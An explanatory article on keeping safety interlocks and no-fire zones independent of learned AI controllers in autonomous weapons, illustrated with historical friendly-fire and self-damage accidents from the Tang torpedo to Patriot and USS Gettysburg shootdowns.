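# Keeping safety interlocks independent of learned controllers in autonomous weapon systems

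## What a safety interlock does in an autonomous weapon

A safety interlock is a mechanism that blocks a hazardous action unless stated conditions hold. For example, the door switch of a microwave oven cuts the power while the door is open. An interlock in a weapon can stop it from moving, arming or firing, whatever the rest of the machine commands.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US military both define it in nearly those words, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Such a weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Some now have a *learned controller*, which is AI software that proposes where the weapon moves,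 aims or fires. Its behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, and nobody can check all of it in advance, so safety depends heavily on the interlock. The interlock is useful only to the extent that it still works when the controller fails, a property engineers call *independence*.

### The parts of a defensive gun

The example here is an imaginary warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, names a real gun of this kind, the US Navy's Phalanx, among the defences that already operate autonomously, and adds that American forces have had such systems for decades. In the example, a learned controller aims the gun.

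The gun's sensors are a radar, a camera and two position sensors on the mount. The position sensors measure *train* (the barrel's horizontal angle) and *elevation* (its vertical angle). The controller uses the radar and camera data to classify each contact as a missile or something else, then orders a train and an elevation and requests fire. An arming circuit readies the gun by feeding in ammunition and switching on the firing supply. A firing circuit then carries a voltage to the primer, the small charge that sets off the propellant. The interlock is a switch in the firing circuit.

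The last part is a human who authorises firing. A missile that comes over the horizon may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so the officer in this example enables the gun beforehand, for a particular area of sky and period of time, instead of approving each burst. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) accepts either arrangement. It calls for human consent to fire, or the consent of a "control entity" (which may be software) under criteria that an operator has set or verified.

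Put together, the gun fires only if four things are true at once:

$$\text{fire} = \text{armed} \land \text{authorised} \land \text{requested} \land \text{clear}$$

The controller determines "requested" and the interlock determines "clear". An interlock can therefore only withhold the voltage; it cannot aim the gun or find a better target. *Runtime assurance* goes further. It uses a checked monitor to observe an unchecked controller during operation and replace or alter unsafe commands, for instance by steering the barrel away from the mast.

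### How the interlock blocks fire

The gun's interlock serves only to prevent *self-damage*, which occurs when a weapon strikes its own platform, crew or munitions. It enforces a *no-fire zone*, a set of directions or times in which the weapon cannot fire, to avoid hitting its own platform or friendly units.

Navies have long built mechanical versions of this device. *Firing Equipment (General)*, part of a US Navy gunner's training manual, describes a "firing cutout" made of a cam that turns as the gun swings horizontally and a follower that moves across the cam as the gun elevates. Each spot on the cam therefore corresponds to one direction of fire. The firing circuit stays closed while the follower is on the low parts of the cam. The cam is raised wherever the barrel would point at the ship, so the follower rises there and opens the circuit. The older textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*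 explains how the crew makes the cam for one type of gun. They put a sight in the bore, swing the gun around the ship, note the lowest safe elevation at each horizontal angle, and transfer the outline to a blank cam.

The cutout leaves the gun free to move. Separate limit stops do the work of halting the mount, as *System Alignment*, from the same manual, explains, and it warns readers not to confuse the two. (It also records that ships have fired into their own superstructures after crews miscut or neglected the cams.)

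According to the older textbook, the 40-mm guns of the time needed 8° of clearance around any structure because they kept firing for a moment after the cutout had acted. A mount that swings at 40° a second and fires its last round 0.2 seconds late, for example, would use up all 8° (the speed and delay are illustrative and don't come from the textbook). This matters for a gun with a learned controller because a margin based on the speeds that last year's controller happened to use may be too small for this year's, while a margin based on the top speed of the mount's motor is enough whatever the controller commands.

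On most main-battery guns of 6-inch bore and above, the cams broke only the electrical firing circuit. The guns also had a percussion circuit, which the cams did not interrupt, and a warning light told the crew not to use it. A trained crew can obey a warning light, but an interlock on only one circuit would not stop a learned controller from firing the primer through the other.

### How a learned controller differs from written software

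Suppose first that engineers write the aiming software by hand. One line computes the missile's velocity from successive radar positions, the next multiplies it by the shell's flight time, and a third adds the result to the missile's present position to get the aim point. Each line implements a requirement, so a reviewer can check the line against it.

A learned controller has no such lines to review. It is a function $u = f(x;\theta)$ that turns sensor data $x$ into a command $u$ by way of a great many adjustable numbers $\theta$. In the simplest kind of training, engineers collect $N$ examples $x_i$ with the right answers $y_i$, and a program adjusts $\theta$ to make the average error small:

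$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures how wrong one answer is. The Department of Defense guide describes machine learning as a way for machines to learn tasks without task-specific programming. That is convenient for the developer and awkward for the reviewer, since no particular number in $\theta$ means "do not aim at the mast".

The formula scores such a controller only on the $N$ training examples, so the controller can fail on inputs unlike them. A controller trained on recordings from the open sea may do well there but misclassify a crane in a harbour. The guide lists this gap between training data and mission data as a concern.

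Retraining creates another difficulty because it can change any of the numbers in $\theta$, and so change behaviour in situations the developers never meant to affect. According to the guide, learning after validation (the check that a system works as intended) nullifies that validation.

The interlock is much easier to test than the learned controller because it has far fewer possible inputs. In steps of one degree, a gun with 360° of train and 100° of elevation can point in 36,000 directions, and a technician with a computer can check the no-fire zone in every one. The controller can't be tested on every possible camera image, because even an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels, with 256 shades each, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ values, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

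A cam that passes every check can still become less effective after the controller changes. The relevant measure is *coverage*, the fraction of the hazardous situations produced by the controller that the interlock or monitor prevents from becoming accidents. Coverage depends on the controller as much as on the interlock. Cutout cams of the older textbook's design protect fixed structure, but not people in the gun's blast area or loose equipment that the crew failed to move. Suppose that in a year of operation a controller requests fire 45 times towards the mast and 5 times while someone stands too near the muzzle. The cam blocks the 45, so coverage is 90% and 5 accidents happen. Developers then retrain the controller, and the following year it produces 20 hazardous requests of each kind. The cam is unchanged and the total number of hazardous requests has fallen from 50 to 40, but coverage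 has fallen to 50% and accidents have risen from 5 to 20.

### Safe states

An interlock that blocks fire should leave the gun in a *safe state*, a condition of acceptable risk for the present mode of operation. According to the Department of Defense guide, "weapons armed" is not a safe state during logistics or before deployment, but it is one when the weapon is engaging a target. The ship's gun is in a safe state in harbour when it is unloaded and its power is off, but having the power off during a missile attack would leave everyone aboard exposed.

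Two design aims therefore conflict. A *fail-safe* gun goes to a safe state when something fails, usually by stopping. A *fail-operational* gun keeps performing its essential function after a failure. For example, it might carry a second position sensor so that it can keep shooting at the missile when the first sensor breaks.

Ordinary naval guns tend to fail safe. *Gun Operation and Misfire Procedures* explains that the firing circuits act as interlocks, so a failed or misaligned switch can leave the gun unable to fire with a round already in the chamber. But the same hardware can also fail dangerously. In the older textbook's test, the crew unloads the gun, points it into the no-fire zone and puts a voltmeter across the firing circuit. Any reading other than zero suggests a defective switch, a short-circuited plug or bad insulation. Any of these faults would let the gun fire at the ship,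 and the crew would not know until they ran the test or fired. A designer who calls an interlock fail-safe therefore has to specify which failures that covers.

### Why separate parts are not enough

Two devices are independent if whatever makes one fail does not also make the other fail. Building the interlock and the controller from separate parts helps, because an interlock on its own computer keeps running when the controller's computer overheats. But separate parts do not guarantee independence. If both devices rely on the same radar, a fault in that radar can make both fail.

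In this example, the gun has a second no-fire zone to prevent *friendly fire*, meaning a weapon striking other forces on its own side. The ship's helicopter is in the air, and the interlock must block any shot within 2° of it. The interlock has its own computer and power supply, and a different team wrote its program. It gets the helicopter's position from the ship's radar, which also gives the controller the missile's position. The radar antenna is mounted slightly crooked, so every bearing comes out 3° too high.

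| | True bearing | Bearing from the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 40° | 43° |
| Helicopter | 43° | 46° |

The radar places the missile at 43°, where the helicopter really is, so the controller aims there. The interlock blocks fire only from 44° to 48°, so the circuit stays closed and the gun fires at the helicopter, even though both computers worked and their programs were correct. This is a *common-cause failure*, the failure of two or more safeguards from one cause, such as a shared sensor, power supply or mistaken assumption.

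A different source for the helicopter's position would have prevented the shot. If the helicopter broadcasts its own location by radio, the blocked band runs from 41° to 45° and the gun does not fire. But the ship uses its compass to turn that location into a bearing, so if the controller depends on the same compass, the designer has to examine the compass next.

The metal cutout can have the same weakness. In the gunner's manual, the cam follows the gun's position. The older textbook describes a cam on a 5-inch mount that turns with the gun train order, the angle that fire control commands. Suppose the controller orders 90°, over open water, and the mount jams at 80°, facing the mast. A cam geared to the mount opens the circuit, but a cam driven by the order is already at 90° and leaves it closed, because it gets information only from the device it is meant to guard against.

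An interlock and a learned controller can fail together if they rely on the same outdated assumption, even if no wire connects them. If a shipyard fits a new crane after the crew has cut the interlock's cam and the developers have trained the controller, both devices still rely on the ship's old layout. The Department of Defense guide has one precept on partitioning safety-significant software physically and functionally, and a separate one on minimising common-cause failures.

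### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Weapons with something like a learned controller appear to be in use already. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had launched it with about five others towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line and had no radio link to it afterwards. When the drone arrived, its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit the wall of the apartment building, near people sheltering there.

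Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators provided the evidence that software made the choice, as reported in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for reaching an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and its code, which showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

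The code is the main evidence here. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that missing antennas alone would prove little, because a drone can also fly a fixed route without a radio. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and their article does not mention the one that killed. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that if the findings hold up, this is the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on such weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

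Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the system had trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Such a system fits the definition of a learned controller. It is unclear how well training on a simulated petrol station prepares software for a real one with flats next door. None of these accounts establishes why the drone missed.

They do not describe an interlock or an arming device either, so it is unclear whether anything on board could have stopped the attack. The only sensors Meduza's summary mentions are the cameras. If there were no others, an interlock meant to detect bystanders would have had to use the same images as the software that picked the target.

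## Automated weapons that hit their own ship, crew or munitions

It is unclear from accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike whether the drone had an interlock. Some older accidents are better documented because the navy or army that owned the weapon investigated them. In most of these, a safeguard existed but did not act. In a few, the weapon hit another ship or aircraft on its own side. This is friendly fire rather than self-damage, but a no-fire zone is the natural safeguard against both.

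### Torpedoes that turned back

On the night of 24 October 1944, the submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo curved left as soon as it was out of the tube, and about 20 seconds later it hit the Tang near the stern. Nine of the crew survived. The US Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, relies on interviews with survivors and on the captain's account, which he wrote from memory after about a year as a prisoner of war.

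The crew do not seem to have been at fault. Shortly before the attack, they spent about an hour on the last two torpedoes, inspecting the gyroscopes and seeing that the steering mechanism moved freely. When the torpedo turned, they went to emergency speed and tried to swing the Tang clear, but this only moved the point of impact further aft.

As a safeguard, the torpedo's warhead armed only after the water flowing past had turned a small impeller enough times, which took about 200 yards, or 12 seconds at 29 knots. But an impeller measures distance through the water, which equals distance from the submarine only if the torpedo runs straight. A torpedo at 29 knots covers about 330 yards in 20 seconds, so if it ends up roughly where it started, it can't have been much more than 165 yards away. The warhead therefore probably armed without ever being 200 yards from the Tang.

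The evidence about USS Tullibee is thinner. The Tullibee fired two torpedoes at a transport north of Palau on 26 March 1944, and a minute or two later an explosion sank the submarine. Of the 80 men on its roster, only C. W. Kuykendall, a gunner's mate who had been on the bridge, survived. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tullibee (SS 284)* is based on his statement. Kuykendall was sure that one of the Tullibee's own torpedoes had circled back, because the crew knew the range and bearing of the enemy escorts. His inference is reasonable, but he did not report seeing the torpedo return. The US Navy report on the Tang mentions the Tullibee only in a footnote, as a loss with evidence of a similar cause.

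According to the same report, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing an *anti-circular-run device*, which shuts a torpedo down when it turns back towards the vessel that fired it. Some homing torpedoes had such devices during the war, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*. The danger to friendly vessels was obvious from the start because a homing torpedo steers itself towards its target. Designers also gave air-dropped torpedoes a ceiling switch, which disabled homing above a preset depth, such as 40 feet, to protect surface ships. For submarines that fired at escorts from below, a floor switch disabled homing below a preset depth to protect the submarine. Both switches were in effect no-fire zones bounded by depth.

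After the war, the specification for the Navy's Mark 35 torpedo included a feature to prevent circular runs, according to NavWeaps. The torpedo also had two safety switches that the crew had to set by hand, one of which prevented the battery from activating by accident. Destroyer crews kept overlooking the battery switch, so torpedoes failed to run, and the designers removed the switch. Reported failures fell sharply, but the torpedo had lost a safeguard against starting by accident.

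A submariner's account published by the Naval Submarine League describes a torpedo whose battery activated inside the tube, inches from the warhead. The motor broke the propeller locks and began to race. The crew changed the submarine's course, hoping that the turn would trip the anti-circular-run switch and stop the motor. It did not, because the torpedo's gyroscope was still caged (locked in place), which immobilised the switch. The crew had to find another way to shut the torpedo down.

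The switch could work only after launch, when the gyroscope was free. It may also fail in the water if the same gyroscope steers the torpedo, because a drifting gyroscope will turn the torpedo without the switch registering a turn. An independent switch would need its own heading reference.

Crews still have a part in this protection. Before launching a Mark 48 torpedo, operators give it settings that include features to protect the submarine. A software update made those features more intuitive, according to the fiscal year 2023 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

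### Phalanx guns that hit friendly ships and aircraft

The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. Its computer applies written rules to the radar data. A contact counts as a target if it is approaching, could still manoeuvre to hit the ship, and is moving within a speed range that the operator can adjust. The rules do not use *identification friend or foe*, the coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. Depending on the mode, the gun then fires automatically or recommends fire to an operator.

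In October 1989, USS El Paso shot down a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast. The falling wreck still met the gun's targeting rules, so the gun fired at it again. Rounds hit the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles, and the battleship USS Missouri launched *chaff*, a cloud of reflective material that creates false radar echoes. The frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic target-acquisition mode. The gun locked onto the Missouri's chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

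The Missouri was two to three nautical miles (roughly 3.5 to 5.5 km) from the Jarrett. The gun's effective range is about 1.5 km, but its rounds can travel about 5.5 km, so they can hit a friendly ship well beyond the effective range. A cutout for the firing ship's own masts would not have prevented either accident, because the rounds went out to sea. Only a no-fire zone that followed the Iwo Jima and the Missouri could have blocked the shots. The Jarrett's crew could also have chosen another mode, although automatic acquisition may well have been sensible under missile attack.

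A clearer case of human error occurred on 4 June 1996, when the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer JDS Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The aircraft's two crew members ejected safely. The gun had either locked onto the aircraft initially or tracked up the tow cable from the target. According to the investigation, the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's engagement envelope, the region in which the gun can engage a target. An interlock that blocked fire until the aircraft was clear would have caught the officer's error, and would have worked equally well against an error by the tracking computer.

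A working no-fire zone does not prevent every accident. In February 1983 the Phalanx on USS Antrim hit a drone at close range, and debris bounced off the sea into the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. The gun had hit the right target in a permitted direction. In May 1994 USS Lake Erie fired two rounds while berthed at Pearl Harbor, during a routine test of the gun's firing circuit. Investigators found that the crew had missed two rounds in the ammunition drive because they had not properly carried out the required inspections.

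The later Block 1B version of the Phalanx has an infrared camera that lets an operator identify a target by eye. The Navy added it to deal with small boats and slow aircraft rather than in response to these accidents, and it does not by itself stop the gun from firing.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's Lohatla training ground. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament four days later. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns stood in a line, 20 m apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. The gun then swung all the way to the left and fired along the line.

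Accounts of the burst differ widely. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had fired hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. At least one of his numbers must be wrong, because that is 120 to 160 rounds a second, while the six barrels of a modern Phalanx together fire 75. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

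The gun had a different safeguard for each of its two modes. In electric mode, the barrels moved freely within boundaries that a computer enforced. In manual mode, the crew aimed at the target and clamped the barrels, and the computed boundaries did not apply. All eight guns were in manual mode that day, so when the right-hand gun began to swing, the computer did not limit where it fired.

The army's board of inquiry found that a pin had broken where the selector lever for hand or motor drive meets the gearbox that turns the gun, according to Semono's *Lekota* (2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police ruled out human negligence and a software fault, which was among the early theories reported in The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies*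 (2007).

Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He told Engelbrecht that, on the information he had, the gun lacked its end-stops, which would have kept the mount within its arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Outsiders have had little chance to check either account, because the army did not publish the board's report. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* carries an opposition party's complaint about this. Even a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, was to hear the findings only if she asked, and then in person from the chief of the defence force.

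The board and Young could both be right about the hardware, since a broken part would explain why the gun swung and missing end-stops would explain why it did not stop. Neither explains why it was firing at the time. The cause of the swing matters less for designing an interlock than for assigning blame, because a stop that acts on the mount itself limits how far the gun can swing whether the fault lies in a pin, a program or the crew's drill.

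The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns during the inquiry, according to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly. The board then recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before they returned to training, redesigning them to be safer to handle, and running a new operational test before the army accepted them again.

### A launch without the key

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally launched a live Harpoon anti-ship missile during a manoeuvre in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. The missile flew 34 km at low altitude, cut several power lines and exploded in a group of trees. It destroyed four empty summer cottages and damaged about 130 other buildings. No one was injured.

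Nobody had activated the ship's launch key, so the navy's investigation attributed the launch to a technical malfunction. It is less clear whether someone also made a mistake. An expert from the Navy Materiel Command had been checking the system after maintenance, and a court convicted him of negligence, but the authorities dropped most of the charges after a second investigation. McDonnell Douglas, which made the missile, later compensated the Danish government for all the damage.

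A launch key is an interlock, and the kinds of fault that the voltmeter test on naval guns checks for could defeat it too. Current may bypass the key switch and reach the missile, or the switch may stay closed when the key is off. Turning the key and confirming that the system can launch would reveal neither fault.

### Fixed and moving no-fire zones

A *fixed* no-fire zone is a set of directions measured from the mount, like the outline on a naval cam. It works for anything that stays in place relative to the gun, such as a mast, or the next gun in the line at Lohatla. A *moving* zone follows something that changes position, such as the Missouri or the Intruder. It needs a source of position data and an allowance for everything that happens between the measurement and the last round's arrival.

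Under design safety precept 5 of the Department of Defense guide, an unmanned system should be unable to fire into its own structure or into other friendly unmanned systems and weapons. Designers should specify "no-point" and "no-fire" areas. As these terms are usually used, a barrel cannot enter a no-point area, but it may cross a no-fire area without shooting. The guide allows hard stops (physical blocks), soft stops (limits in the control system) or both. Because a soft stop is part of the control system, it must at least run on a separate computer from the learned controller to be independent of it.

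The guide gives an example in which a system uses the wrong no-fire area and shoots its own platform. The stop might work correctly but enforce the wrong boundary, as would a cam that the crew cut before the shipyard added a crane. To find the error, testers have to compare the gun's behaviour with the platform's current layout, because repeating the original tests against the stored boundary would not reveal it.

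In another example, a defensive weapon fires immediately after an offensive one is launched, and the two weapons collide. The guide also mentions a drone that loses navigation control and flies into others in its swarm, which no restriction on firing would prevent. The guide does not link any of these illustrations to identified incidents, so they are evidence only of what the military's safety engineers thought worth guarding against.

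The collision between weapons is difficult to prevent because a missile that has just left its launcher is both close and fast. If it crosses the line of fire at speed $v$ and distance $R$, the zone has to reach ahead of its last reported position by an angle of about

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{v\,(t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{flight}})}{R}$$

where $t_{\text{report}}$ is the age of the position report, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the gun takes to cease fire, and $t_{\text{flight}}$ is the time a round takes to cover the distance. Take a missile 300 m away and moving at 200 m/s, with a report 0.5 seconds old, a gun that needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and rounds that arrive in 0.3 seconds (all illustrative figures). The missile moves 200 m in that time, so $\alpha$ is about 34°. A margin of a few degrees, which might be ample for a distant ship, would be useless.

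The guide advises designers to consider the moving zones that weapon timing sequences create. One way is to wire the interlock to the launcher, so that the launch signal blocks a whole sector of sky for, say, five seconds, starting before the missile moves. The interlock then does not have to track the missile and depends less on the radar that the controller uses. However, the gun cannot defend that sector while it is blocked.

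A moving zone also has to extend beyond the gun's effective range. If the Jarrett's gun had been set to avoid only friendly ships within that range, the Missouri would not have been covered.

### Why the accidents give no failure rates

To estimate how often a safeguard fails, an engineer needs to know how many times it was needed and how many accidents occurred. Accident reports give only the second number. One of the 24 torpedoes the Tang fired on its final patrol circled back, or about 4%. But historians single out that patrol because of how it ended, and including patrols on which every torpedo ran straight would lower the figure. Accident reports also miss some losses. Nobody could have reported the Tullibee's circular run if Kuykendall, its only survivor, had died with the rest of the crew.

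The sheared pins at Lohatla come closer to giving a rate, because the army examined all 48 guns and found the defect in ten. But that is the share of guns with a worn part, not the chance that a gun will swing round and fire. Coverage is even harder to estimate from such cases, because it depends on how often the safeguard worked in hazardous situations, and navies don't hold an inquiry each time a cutout opens a circuit as intended.

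None of these weapons had a learned controller. When the Phalanx fired at chaff, an investigator could go through its written rules and see why the cloud qualified as a target. A learned controller has no such list, and it might fire at chaff in one wind and ignore it in another. Some of the failures would be the same with any controller. The Tang's arming device would have measured the wrong distance whatever was steering the torpedo, and Lohatla's computed boundaries would still have been missing in manual mode. Designers can therefore learn from these accidents which gaps to look for, but not how often a learned controller would encounter them.

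## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft

A no-fire zone limits where a weapon can fire, but an air defence crew also has to identify its target, because friendly aircraft and enemy missiles may cross the same patch of sky within minutes of each other. Systems larger than the Phalanx typically have four safeguards against shooting down their own side. *Classification* sorts radar contacts by type, such as aircraft or missile. An *identification signal*, normally an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, marks an aircraft as friendly. Data links to other radars and to headquarters provide a *shared air picture*, so that one unit can correct another's mistake. Finally, a person has to consent to the launch.

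Despite these safeguards, US Army Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. In 2003 its job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and it had no general air defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But crews could fire in self-defence at *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

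Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading directly at the battery. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a Patriot missile. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet (5,500 m) and killed the pilot and the navigator.

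The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and an aircraft descending towards the base could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, however, the computer might have missed a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

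Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not respond. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. The Board considered a power failure the most likely explanation and ruled out the navigator having switched the IFF off. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, and the crew could follow the procedure for flying home with a broken IFF only if they knew theirs was broken.

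The battery could not try Mode 1 instead, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes. Without the equipment, the crew also lacked the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

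The Mode 1 codes might not have saved this aircraft. If a power failure had shut down the Tornado's IFF completely, it could not have answered in either mode. The Board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

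In addition to the Board's recommendations, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure, and that the armed forces examine their doctrine to improve liaison and airspace co-ordination. The first two measures would give crews a chance to find out that their IFF equipment had failed, though they would not make it more reliable.

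### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same aircraft and took it for a missile heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

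A crew has good reason to trust its conclusion when others reach it independently. The command centre did not reach its conclusion independently, because it was acting on the first battery's report. The second battery had its own radar, but if both batteries used the same classification criteria, an error in those criteria could have misled both about the same aircraft. This is only a possibility, because Central Command's summary does not explain why anyone mistook the aircraft for a faster missile.

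The units here did have a shared air picture, which had been very poor at the Tornado's battery, but it made matters worse by spreading the mistake. A link between two units can correct an error only if one has better information and the other defers to it.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

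That ratio matters because it affects how far a crew should trust a missile symbol. Suppose that one flight in 100 matches the missile profile at some point, that one in 20 fails to answer an IFF challenge, and that the two problems are unrelated (these rates are illustrative). The number of friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles is then

$$F = 41{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 20$$

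If the computer also labels all $M = 9$ real missiles correctly, the share of missile symbols that are really friendly aircraft is

$$\frac{F}{F+M} \approx \frac{20}{29} \approx 69\%$$

In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, 20 of 920 missile symbols, or about 2%, would be friendly aircraft. With identical equipment, a crew that fires at every missile symbol would nearly always be right in that war but usually be wrong in Iraq. Likewise, a crew cannot judge how far to trust a learned classifier from its test accuracy without knowing how many friendly aircraft are in the area.

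According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. The Board recommended more operator control and better links between air defence systems. It also wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that those exercises had never led to a robust repair.

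It also proposed safe return corridors. A corridor is a no-fire zone through which friendly aircraft fly home, and it protects an aircraft even if its IFF has failed and the computer has labelled it a missile. It works only if the pilot stays inside it and every battery has the right map. An enemy who learns the route could also send missiles along it. The Tornado had no such protection, although its crew followed the published speed and height procedures. Whoever wrote those procedures had not considered the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire.

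Unlike for the torpedo and gun accidents, the number of flights is known for these two losses, giving a rate of about one loss per 20,000 flights. This rate does not measure how often any safeguard failed, because many of the flights may never have come within range of a battery.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

The cruiser Gettysburg commanded the air defence of the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. On 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and more of the aircraft switched to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times, which quotes the Navy's investigation.

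Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the returning aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time (22 December locally), the Gettysburg launched an SM-2 missile at one of them, a jet equipped as a refuelling tanker. The two people on board first assumed the missile was meant for a drone, but ejected when it turned towards them. Rescuers later picked them up.

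A second Super Hornet, which had refuelled from the tanker shortly before, was about a minute behind it. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the cruiser and turn towards them. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the pilot lit the afterburners and held on to the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and hit the water. They escaped because of their speed and because the missile's motor had burned out, not because of any safeguard on the ship. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

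Several pieces of equipment had been working badly. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, had deteriorated over several weeks. It went down for about three hours that evening, recovering at least two hours before the launches. The ship's IFF system intermittently displayed stale replies or omitted replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, and at times did not match replies with the tracks on the ships' shared radar network. The crew members on duty did not know about these faults. The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar too.

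A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. A second ship with the same software would therefore have been a poor check on the Gettysburg's identification of the jets. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships share.

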